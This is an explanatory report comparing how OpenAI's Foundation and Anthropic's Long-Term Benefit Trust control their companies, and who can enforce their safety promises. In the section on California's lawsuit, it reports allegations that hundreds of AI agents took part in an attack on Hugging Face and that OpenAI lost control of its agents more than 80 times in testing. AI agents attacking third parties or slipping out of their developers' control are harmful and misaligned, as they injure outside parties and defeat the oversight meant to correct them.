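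OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit. Parent companies often put their own people on a subsidiary's board, and a Foundation board with no seats at the Group would depend on managers for information and might learn of a dangerous project late. With the overlap, people who owe a duty to the charity take part in every decision that reaches the Group's board. If they put the charity's mission first, the Foundation has more control than its formal powers suggest.

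Critics doubt that the nine people who sit on both the Foundation and Group boards will put the mission first. As Foundation directors, they owe their duties to the mission and the public, but as Group directors they must also consider shareholders' financial interests, except on safety and security. Not For Private Gain argues that if they are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove them becomes "effectively meaningless".

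If the Group's board approved a product that made a lot of money but did little for humanity, the Foundation's board could replace the directors who voted for it. But those directors hold nine of the Foundation's eleven votes, so they would be judging their own decision, and Kolter and Christiano could not outvote them. The safety committee is a partial exception because it can act without a vote of the whole board, but the Foundation's board can change the committee's authority. Under the California agreement, the power to halt a release must continue, but other material changes require only advance notice to the attorney general.

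Not For Private Gain also points out that if the nine directors did put the company first, the Class N stock would protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft, much as special voting stock protects the founders of other technology companies. The group cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit as a defense against a hostile takeover by Musk. Such a defense can also protect the mission, but only if the directors care more about the mission than about their own positions.

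The agreement contains two weak safeguards against divided loyalty. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training, given by the Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, on their separate duties. A majority of the Group's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But the Group's board decides who meets that test.

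Altman is the only manager among the nine, so the board easily passes the employment part of the test, but several members have business ties to OpenAI. Vélez and Vince run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, reports that Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. It also reports that Altman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. These ties don't prove that anyone voted improperly, but they give several of the people responsible for putting the mission first outside reasons to want OpenAI's business to grow.

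OpenAI had promised that within a year, a second Foundation director would not sit on the Group's board. It met that promise about seven weeks early, when Christiano joined the Foundation's board on September 9, 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer and sits on the safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

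The appointment changed the overlap between the boards less than it might have. The California agreement called for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI's own page described a director who would "transition" to that role. Both phrases suggest that someone on both boards would leave the Group's. No one did, and OpenAI instead added a new person, which satisfied Delaware's version of the condition. Even the *OpenAI Report Card* counts the requirement as met. Seven people sat on both boards at closing, and nine did a year later.

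## How Anthropic's trust and founders divide control

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is responsible for guarding Anthropic's mission, a role that a charity has at OpenAI. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and elect some of its directors. Because the trustees are separate from the board, Anthropic avoids OpenAI's problem of directors judging their own decisions. Anthropic's problem is that seven founders have held a majority of the general shareholder vote since its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the trust's majority on the board depends on a seat that the trust cannot fill alone.

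### The trust as first set up

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic wrote into the documents for its first funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to redesign it. When Anthropic closed its third round, the Series C, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds.

The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law. An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, such as someone's children, while the trustees of a purpose trust serve a stated aim. The LTBT's trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances the same three interests as any PBC. Their duty is looser than that of an OpenAI Foundation director, who serves only a charity's mission. An LTBT trustee could accept a somewhat riskier release because it would earn a great deal of money and still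 be meeting the trust's terms.

According to the lawyers who designed the trust, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Class T stock would let the trust elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. Each step came after a set time or when Anthropic had raised a set amount of money, and the trust was to have a majority within four years. Anthropic said it went slowly because it wanted to be able to correct an experiment and because it thought young companies work best with few people to answer to. Investors in the Series C and later rounds got a board seat at the same time.

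In 2023 the lawyers called Class T stock's financial claim "very small", and Anthropic's filings now give the stock no economic rights. The trust used to hold 1,000 Class T shares, but a September 2026 charter amendment merged them into one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The merger did not change the trust's power, because the charter gives the right to elect directors to the class as a whole.

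### Who the trustees are and what they may do

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the research organization RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Shah still chairs the trust. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one of the five places was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, the document setting out the terms of its share sale.

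Sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit. The lawyers saw the short terms as a form of accountability, because the trustees' peers would reassess them often. But nobody outside the trust votes on reappointment, so trustees who get along could keep reappointing each other for decades.

The company has some influence over appointments. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees had to consult the directors and chief executive and consider their views. Zinner reports that the prospectus describes advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee.

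Trustees may ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The trust also gets advance notice of certain major actions, and loops gives two examples from the charter: transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the company's shares.

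Advance notice gives the trustees much less power than a veto would. If Anthropic planned to transfer a powerful model to another company, the trustees would hear about it beforehand and could press their directors to vote no, or replace those directors. They could not block the transfer themselves, whereas the OpenAI Foundation could block a sale of material assets. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy.

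Publishing two documents would settle much of what remains uncertain about the trust. One is the trust agreement, which governs the trustees. The other is a voting agreement that the trust appears to be a party to, and that might limit whom it can elect. Neither was public on October 7, 2026, when loops asked Anthropic to publish both and guessed that the company might do so as part of its listing. A company can reasonably keep customer contracts private, but secrecy seems harder to justify for the rules of a body that exists partly to protect the public.

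### What the founders gained from the listing

In October 2026 the board had seven seats. Holders of common stock elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors holding preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the other four seats, and had been entitled to a majority since February.

The trust had rarely held that majority in practice. Its appointee Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined in mid-April, and another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. The trust had not replaced Kreps by early October, so its directors outnumbered the other three for a few weeks at most. After Kreps left, the board could tie, and the charter let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

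The listing removed the separate investor seat and put three seats to a general shareholder vote, in which the founders have a majority. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the founders had never had extra voting power, and that the plan to give it to them would help insulate them from outside shareholders.

That majority comes from a single Class F share held by Founder LLC, whose first members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not among them, though Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him a cofounder, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

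The charter now has five classes of common stock, and the company offered only Class A to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Zinner's account of the final prospectus describe the rights of each class as follows:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Money |
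|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full economic rights |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects four of seven directors, one subject to extra approval; no general vote | None |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
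| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | None |

Anthropic's Class N stock gives its holders a financial stake without control, nearly the opposite of OpenAI's Class N stock. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares. Amazon's stake was worth roughly $250 billion after the first day of trading, but it gives Amazon no vote for directors. If Amazon sells to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes. This would dilute the votes of other Class A holders but not those of the founders, who always keep 50.1% of the vote.

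Public shareholders cannot win a vote by themselves. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion Class A shares in the offering, including the underwriters' extra allotment, for about $93.5 billion at $83 each. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report reposted by Ya Libnan, warned that Class A shareholders might have little practical influence.

Class A holders might have a lot of influence if the founders deadlock. Founder LLC casts its votes as a block, and if a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree, its votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A holders vote. If 60% of Class A votes supported a shareholder proposal during a deadlock, 60% of the Class F votes would go to it too, and it would pass. Dario Amodei therefore cannot use the founders' 50.1% unless enough of the others agree with him.

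### Whether the trust has a majority

Descriptions of the new board seem to conflict. Anthropic's filing states that Class T directors "together will constitute a majority" of the authorized board. According to Ortutay's Associated Press report, the trust has only three of the seven seats outright, and the other shareholders have three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay reports the founders are expected to control.

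The two accounts describe the same seven seats. In Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, the trust elects four directors, one of whom needs additional approval. Ortutay describes that director as the seventh. Anthropic can call the Class T directors a majority because that director's seat belongs to the trust's class, but the trust can be sure of filling only three of the seven seats with people of its choice.

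It is unclear when the approval requirement began. loops described the charter in force in early October and mentioned four trust seats but no such condition, so the requirement may have begun with the listing. If so, the trust gave up a significant part of its power in 2026 but kept its formal majority.

Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors on their nominating committees, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's power to elect a majority of the board therefore lets a founder sit on the committee that can refuse the trust's choice for the deciding seat.

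Nasdaq's rules don't explain how the founders would control the whole committee. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of the board decides who sits on a committee. If that rule applied here, four directors loyal to the trust could change the committee's membership and then approve whomever the trust wanted. Ortutay's report that the founders are expected to control the committee suggests either that Anthropic's governing documents prevent this or that nobody expects those four directors to try.

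### A disputed release, seat by seat

In the earlier example, an AI company's safety researchers want two more months of testing, which would cost $600 million in revenue. Suppose the company is Anthropic, its trustees support the delay, its founders want to release the model now, and the board must decide. This example assumes that each director votes the way the body that elected them wants. Real directors may not, but the assumption shows the limits of each side's power.

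The trust and the founders can each count on three votes, so the result depends on the seventh seat. If one of the trust's three directors favors release, the trustees can replace that person without asking anyone at the company. The founders can count on their three because Founder LLC, with its 50.1%, decides who holds the seats filled by general vote.

| Seventh seat | Votes for delay | Votes for release | Result |
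|---|---|---|---|
| Held by someone who favors delay | 4 | 3 | The model waits |
| Held by someone who favors release | 3 | 4 | The model goes out |
| Vacant | 3 | 3 | A tie |

Once a dispute over a release starts, both the trustees and the founders would find it hard to replace the seventh director. The trustees cannot replace a director who favors release unless the nominating committee agrees. The committee's power to withhold consent doesn't help the founders remove a director who favors delay, because a refusal leaves that director in place.

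Before a dispute arises, the trustees and the founders both have some say over who fills the seat. The founders cannot nominate anyone themselves, so the trustees could keep nominating people who take safety seriously. But the committee could keep rejecting them, which would leave the seat vacant.

A vacant seat would probably help the founders. Under the charter in force before the listing, Dario Amodei would have broken a tie. If the new charter dropped that rule, a tied motion would fail, whether it was to approve the release or to delay it. Companies don't usually need a board vote to launch a product, so the trust's directors would more likely be the ones asking the board to act, and a tie would leave the managers free to go ahead.

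Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the company would have to "go through the effort of removing directors", and might not be able to remove a majority. The seat count supports his point, but the founders have no assured majority either. To win a vote, each side needs the seventh director or someone from the other side. Directors may well not vote in blocs, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, whom the trust elected and who serves as lead independent director.

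### Overruling or ending the trust

All of this assumes that the trust keeps its powers, but Anthropic's original 2023 design included ways to change them. The trustees could agree on changes with the stockholders, or with the board until the trust could elect a majority of it. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong, and the required supermajority rose as the trust gained power.

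Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the size of that supermajority in their 2023 accounts. A figure of 85% of the voting power has since circulated for the period before the listing. At that threshold, any group with more than 15% of the votes could have saved the trust, and the founders and employees might have managed that together, whereas at 60%, outside investors would have needed far fewer allies to abolish it. An earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. A high threshold would answer much of that complaint, but Anthropic had not published the threshold.

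People who looked for the override in the charter did not find it. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post on an earlier version, concluded that the Class T stock would last forever unless the trust agreed to convert it, a reading it said "seems crazy". In the 2026 version, loops similarly found that converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several share classes.

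The descriptions of the charter and the failsafe can both be accurate if the failsafe works through the trust agreement, as loops supposes. The Class T share gives its holder the right to elect directors, and the trust agreement governs how the trustees use that right. Stockholders who could rewrite the agreement could leave the trust owning the share but change who the trustees are, or what they must do with it. So a reader cannot judge how secure the trust is from the charter alone.

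In June 2026, the investors' power still looked like the main threat to the trust. Fried and Reiter think a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, and they count this as an advantage for investors over OpenAI's structure (Fortune, 2026).

The listing seems to have moved that power to insiders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). This would explain why Anthropic created Class E, a stock that pays nothing and votes only on limited matters. It would also explain why the founders receive none of it, since an employee vote would be a poor check on the founders if they could cast part of it. Anthropic writes in its own summary that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, which leaves room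 for an override.

Mowshowitz's conclusion comes from the first public version of the filing, and the final terms could differ in detail. But the voting power of the new share classes also supports it. All the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the vote, so outside investors acting alone can no longer pass any override that counts votes as a general shareholder vote does.

It is debatable whether the public is safer with these people holding the override. Outside investors, who are the most likely to want to drop a costly safety policy, can no longer abolish the trust by themselves. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its mission and might refuse to help the founders weaken the trust. But the founders run the company, so they are the people the trust most needs to be able to check. Employees who own a lot of Anthropic's stock also stand to gain or lose money from a disputed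 launch, even though their Class E shares give them no financial stake.

### When the founders leave

The founders' majority will last only until most of them have gone and the Class F share has ended. Class A holders will then decide the general vote by themselves. At that point, Anthropic plans to divide the board into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer with most of the Class A stock would then have to wait years to fill even the seats open to it.

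Mowshowitz expects the LTBT to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, since nobody else would hold a comparable block of power. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The first trustees fit that description fairly well, as three of the five came from charities or global health. If trustees keep choosing successors like themselves, people with similar backgrounds could end up with the most power over a leading AI company without anyone outside the trust having voted for them.

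KSL reports that, under the filing, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose even if the trust lost its Class T stock to someone with no commitment to the mission. This protection is weak, because directors decide how much weight to give the public benefit, and the new stockholder would be choosing directors.

### Next to the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over its company than the LTBT has over Anthropic, because it holds vetoes and can stop a release. But the LTBT is more separate from the people it oversees, since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the OpenAI Group board.

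| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the company's directors | The Foundation | The LTBT and, in practice, the founders |
| How many the guardian body picks | All nine | Four of seven, one only with a board committee's consent |
| Who can remove the guardians | The Foundation's own board; the company's shareholders cannot | Fellow trustees, by not renewing a term; founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz |
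| Whether the guardian body has a financial stake | Yes, an estimated 22% or 23% of the company | No |

Because the trust owns no stake in Anthropic, an expensive delay would cost it nothing, whereas the OpenAI Foundation would bear part of the cost of a delay at OpenAI. But with no dividends or shares to sell, the trust depends on Anthropic for the staff and information it needs to oversee the company. It also has nothing to give away, and the stock that Anthropic has pledged to public causes goes to a separate fund.

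## Who can enforce the promises

If the OpenAI Foundation's directors let the company release a dangerous model to make money, they would breach their duty to the charity's mission. The people the mission is meant to benefit could not sue them. Enforcing that duty is mainly up to two elected officials, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates.

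### Why the job falls to an attorney general

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust will probably notice if money goes missing, and they can sue. A charity like the Foundation serves too many people for each of them to have the right to sue, but if nobody had it, dishonest directors would have little to fear. Charity law therefore gives that right to the attorney general, whom the Delaware Department of Justice describes as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries.

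California also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there. Its attorney general can ask questions, issue subpoenas (formal demands for documents or testimony) and sue. The office can ask a court to block a transaction, recover misused assets or remove directors. With OpenAI, it began by asking questions. In a December 2024 letter, a deputy attorney general asked how the company planned to move assets out of its nonprofit (The Markup, 2025). The letter cited OpenAI's founding documents, which irrevocably dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose.

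The attorney general may also let a private person, called a relator, sue in the state's name. A charity's directors can sometimes sue too. The *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, which urged California to act against OpenAI, cites *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a 1964 case in which the California Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees sue the majority. If that rule covers a Delaware charity working in California, Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano could sue the Foundation's other directors.

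The attorneys general supervise the charity and can act on the company only through it. According to Not For Private Gain, they could intervene if the Foundation kept Group directors who undermined the mission, or if its safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Either case would be hard to win, because the state would have to show that the directors were disloyal or careless, not just wrong.

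### What OpenAI promised the two states

The main promises are in California's memorandum of October 27, 2025, which has 28 clauses, and in Delaware's Statement of No Objection, issued the next day. The table lists the California promises and the matching Delaware paragraphs that Not For Private Gain cites.

| California clause | Promise | How long it lasts, or what limits it | Delaware paragraph |
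|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both headquarters stay in California | Gives way to the mission and the directors' duties | None cited |
| 2, 7 | The Foundation keeps control and its vetoes | While it holds the Class N stock | 1, for control |
| 3 | The Group has the same mission as the nonprofit | Describes the mission "as of the Recapitalization" | 2 |
| 4 | The Group publishes the OpenAI Charter | No end date | 3 |
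| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety issues | No end date | 6 |
| 9–11 | The safety committee keeps its powers and a separate chair | No end date; the state gets notice of material changes to its authority | 7–9 |
| 12 | OpenAI works to reduce risks to teens and others | No end date and no measure of success | None cited |
| 13 | The Group gives the Foundation staff, research and model access | Until the Foundation agrees in writing to end it | 11 |
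| 14 | A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Due within a year; no minimum term | 12 |
| 15, 16 | Most Group directors are independent, as are all members of three key committees | No end date; the Group's board judges independence | 13, 14 |
| 17, 18 | Yearly public reports and regular meetings with the state | No end date | 15, 16 |
| 19, 20 | Notice of major changes, with expert review | 21 days | 17, 18 |
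| 21 | Directors on both boards take training | Yearly | 19 |

California's clause 4 only requires the Group to publish the OpenAI Charter, which "describes the principles" it will use. The Charter is a statement of principles, not the company's legal charter. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A lawyer in Delaware's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain. But Not For Private Gain concludes that the promise would legally bind the Group only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

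Other clauses also help the state. In clause 6, OpenAI agrees that the nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets in California, so it would be hard to argue later that California has no authority over the nonprofit. Clause 9 requires OpenAI to give the attorney general the unpublished contract on the safety committee's approval rights, so the state can check what the contract covers even though the public can't.

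The parties to the memorandum are the attorney general, acting for the people of California, and the Foundation. The Group did not sign it. If the Group failed to publish its yearly report, the state's simplest claim would be against the Foundation, which would then have to use its power over the Group.

### Notice, breach and release

Under clause 19, the Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to:

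- a change of control of the Group;
- a change to the Group's mission;
- a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of the state.

The list doesn't include a sale of the Foundation's ordinary shares, so the Foundation could sell its whole financial stake without giving notice under this clause.

If the Foundation's board wanted to give up its Class N stock and hand control to investors, it would have to send the attorney general all the material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. The attorney general could hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but no clause lets the state forbid the deal. To stop it, California would have to persuade a judge that the directors were breaching their duties or the memorandum, probably within the three-week notice period.

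The memorandum sets no fine or other automatic penalty for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the state could ask for an order making the Foundation keep its promises. The state might also try to reopen the deal. Under clause 22, California's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts, and clause 28 reserves all the attorney general's rights. But a judge would be reluctant to undo the recapitalization now that new investors have relied on it. An order to strengthen the Foundation's position seems more realistic.

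The agreement has no expiry date and ends only if OpenAI and the attorney general both consent in writing. It has no separate procedure for amendments, but the two parties can presumably also change it by mutual consent. Neither step requires a judge's approval or a public hearing, so a future attorney general who was friendlier to OpenAI could agree to release the company from every promise.

Delaware's document records Attorney General Kathy Jennings's decision not to object, which she made only after securing commitments from OpenAI. Delaware may matter more in a dispute over the loyalty of the Foundation's directors, because its law governs their duties. Not For Private Gain quotes Jennings as saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

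### What California has done since

When the deal closed, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had secured concessions to protect charitable assets and safety (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In May 2026, critics at EyesOnOpenAI (2026) urged Bonta to revisit the agreement, arguing that evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts. They wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a check on whether the governance terms were working.

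Later that month the coalition asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras's website listed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever as investors, along with Altman and D'Angelo. The coalition argued that their holdings should have triggered California's procedure for approving self-dealing transactions.

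In July, Orson Aguilar and Bracy wrote that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in reply to their public records request. They did not say what it was about. It may have been about the charity or something else, such as children's safety. It probably wasn't about the Hugging Face attack, because they published only a day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and Bonta announced a formal investigation of that in August.

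The later investigation has a clearer scope. By the end of September, it covered "incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI" and its models, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta sued the Foundation and the Group in San Francisco on November 16.

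The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous. It alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, the regular meetings promised in clause 18 to give the office "timely information" have not worked well.

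In the complaint, Bonta cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not charity law. He blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, which is close to saying that the Foundation neglected its mission. But under these laws, the state doesn't have to prove that any Foundation director was disloyal, and it can also ask for civil penalties and an order to remove the danger. The laws would also apply to an AI company with no charity behind it. A drawback of suing the Foundation is that any penalty it pays would come out of money meant for charitable purposes.

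Other states have also relied on consumer law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* names the Foundation as a defendant under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. In June, a coalition of 42 attorneys general demanded information about OpenAI's advertising, data practices and treatment of minors, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. OpenAI said it was cooperating, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

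### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, tried to enforce the company's promises himself. He claimed that OpenAI had deceived him by taking his money and then abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), he wanted a federal court to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business.

Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, first applied to be relators, but California's attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's court filing, *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The office said that Musk had not shown how his case would benefit the public and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had made an unsolicited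 bid for those assets. Charity law restricts private suits partly because of plaintiffs like Musk, who may care about the charity's mission but also runs a competitor.

On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, so it did not settle whether OpenAI broke its promises. The trial was still useful to other critics, such as EyesOnOpenAI, because it put executives' messages and sworn testimony on the public record.

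### Asking the securities regulator

OpenAI's plan to list its shares gave critics another regulator to appeal to, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. On May 12, 2026, Montana's attorney general and nine others asked the SEC to vet OpenAI's filings carefully. They were worried about Altman's personal investments and about state pension funds that would be "forced buyers" of the stock through pooled funds, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

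EyesOnOpenAI followed with its own letter, in which Aguilar and Bracy asked the SEC to pause the offering, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks that control by a charity poses to investors. The SEC appears not to have replied publicly, and it has had little reason to hurry because the listing is now planned for 2027.

A coalition that wants the charity to be strong may still have good reason to warn investors about the charity's strength, because full disclosure might reveal how the safety committee's contract works or how OpenAI defines a safety decision, which the public can't find out now. The SEC could make OpenAI describe its promises accurately and punish it for misleading investors, but it could not otherwise make OpenAI keep those promises.

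### Public Citizen's route around charity law

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, urged the attorneys general in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* to reject a plan to give OpenAI's nonprofit a $100 billion stake. The group argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023. When both officials allowed the recapitalization, the group had no charity-law claim of its own to bring.

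On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

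The law suits advocacy groups because it covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" conduct by any business, including Google and Meta, which have neither a controlling charity nor a public benefit charter. Plaintiffs need not be shareholders, donors or charity directors. They must have lost money or property because of the conduct, but in 2023 the California Supreme Court decided that an advocacy group can meet that test by diverting staff time to fight a practice that threatens its mission. A winning plaintiff can't get damages but can get a court order, which is what these groups want.

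The plaintiffs will have difficulty persuading a judge that building a powerful model is unfair in the legal sense. Many judges would let legislators decide whether to halt an industry. The suit also treats OpenAI like the other four companies and doesn't ask anyone to enforce OpenAI's particular promises.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has no controlling charity, so no attorney general supervises its Long-Term Benefit Trust the way the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the Foundation. Because it is a purpose trust, it also has no beneficiaries who could sue, so someone else must be able to hold the trustees to its purpose. Anthropic's lawyers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023 that the trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic itself and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough,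 but they did not say how much or how long.

These enforcers would have good reason to sue if the trustees were too strict, for instance by choosing directors who held back every profitable model, but much less reason if the trustees were too lenient. If the trustees stopped caring about safety and approved whatever the founders wanted, the company would be very unlikely to sue to make them stricter, and most investors would be content. A few committed stockholders might try, but they would need a large enough holding and would probably need to see the unpublished trust agreement. The trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution, but its narrow role is mostly to keep the trust under Delaware law.

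Anthropic must still obey the law that applies to every business, so California could sue it over an accident like the one at Hugging Face or over a false claim about safety. Suing over the trustees' choice of weak directors would be much harder. Bonta said in September that his office was looking "very closely" at both companies (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

### How much the attorneys general give the public

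The argument for relying on elected attorneys general is that their pressure has already led OpenAI to drop its December 2024 plan. EyesOnOpenAI says it helped push California to investigate. Californians could organize and write to an official who needed votes and had the power to act, whereas Anthropic's critics have no such official to appeal to.

The attorneys general had unusual leverage in 2025 because OpenAI wanted to close a deal worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and either state could have delayed it in court. Now that the deal is done, the states have to watch a fast-moving company and find violations themselves, which takes more people and gives them less to bargain with.

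California and Delaware can staff a big case, but day-to-day supervision is harder to staff. California's complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, and Delaware hired outside counsel and the investment bank Moelis to review the recapitalization. Under the memorandum, however, the Foundation pays for outside experts only when they review the major changes that require 21 days' notice. If California wants an expert to judge whether the safety committee was right to allow a release, it has to find the money elsewhere.

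The states also want things from OpenAI besides safety. The memorandum's preamble credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to California's economy, and its first clause is about keeping the headquarters there. Bonta listed OpenAI's staying in California among the concessions he had won. An attorney general who pushed too hard could be blamed for driving away a major employer. This risk has not stopped Bonta from acting against OpenAI. In September 2026, he called scrutiny of the AI companies "a top priority", and he sued OpenAI less than two months later.

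The most serious objection is that an attorney general can decide not to act, and the public generally cannot make a court overrule that choice. Bonta was probably right to turn Musk away, but the same discretion let him accept a recapitalization that many charities opposed, and would let him ignore the request for a new valuation. People outside California and Delaware cannot vote against the officials who represent them, although the mission is supposed to benefit everyone.

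The public therefore has more power over OpenAI than over Anthropic, but that power works best when OpenAI needs a state's cooperation. As of early December 2026, the suits California and Florida had brought relied on laws that apply to any business, and neither state had asked a court to decide whether the Foundation's directors were putting the mission first.

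## What the OpenAI nonprofit gave up for its stake

Until October 2025, the OpenAI nonprofit had a right to all the profit left over once investors and employees had received a fixed maximum. When OpenAI recapitalized that month, the nonprofit exchanged that right for ordinary shares and a warrant, which is a right to get more shares later. Critics think the nonprofit received too little in return. Whether they are right depends mostly on how valuable OpenAI becomes.

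### Capped profits

OpenAI set up its for-profit business, which it called a "capped-profit" company, in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and everything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

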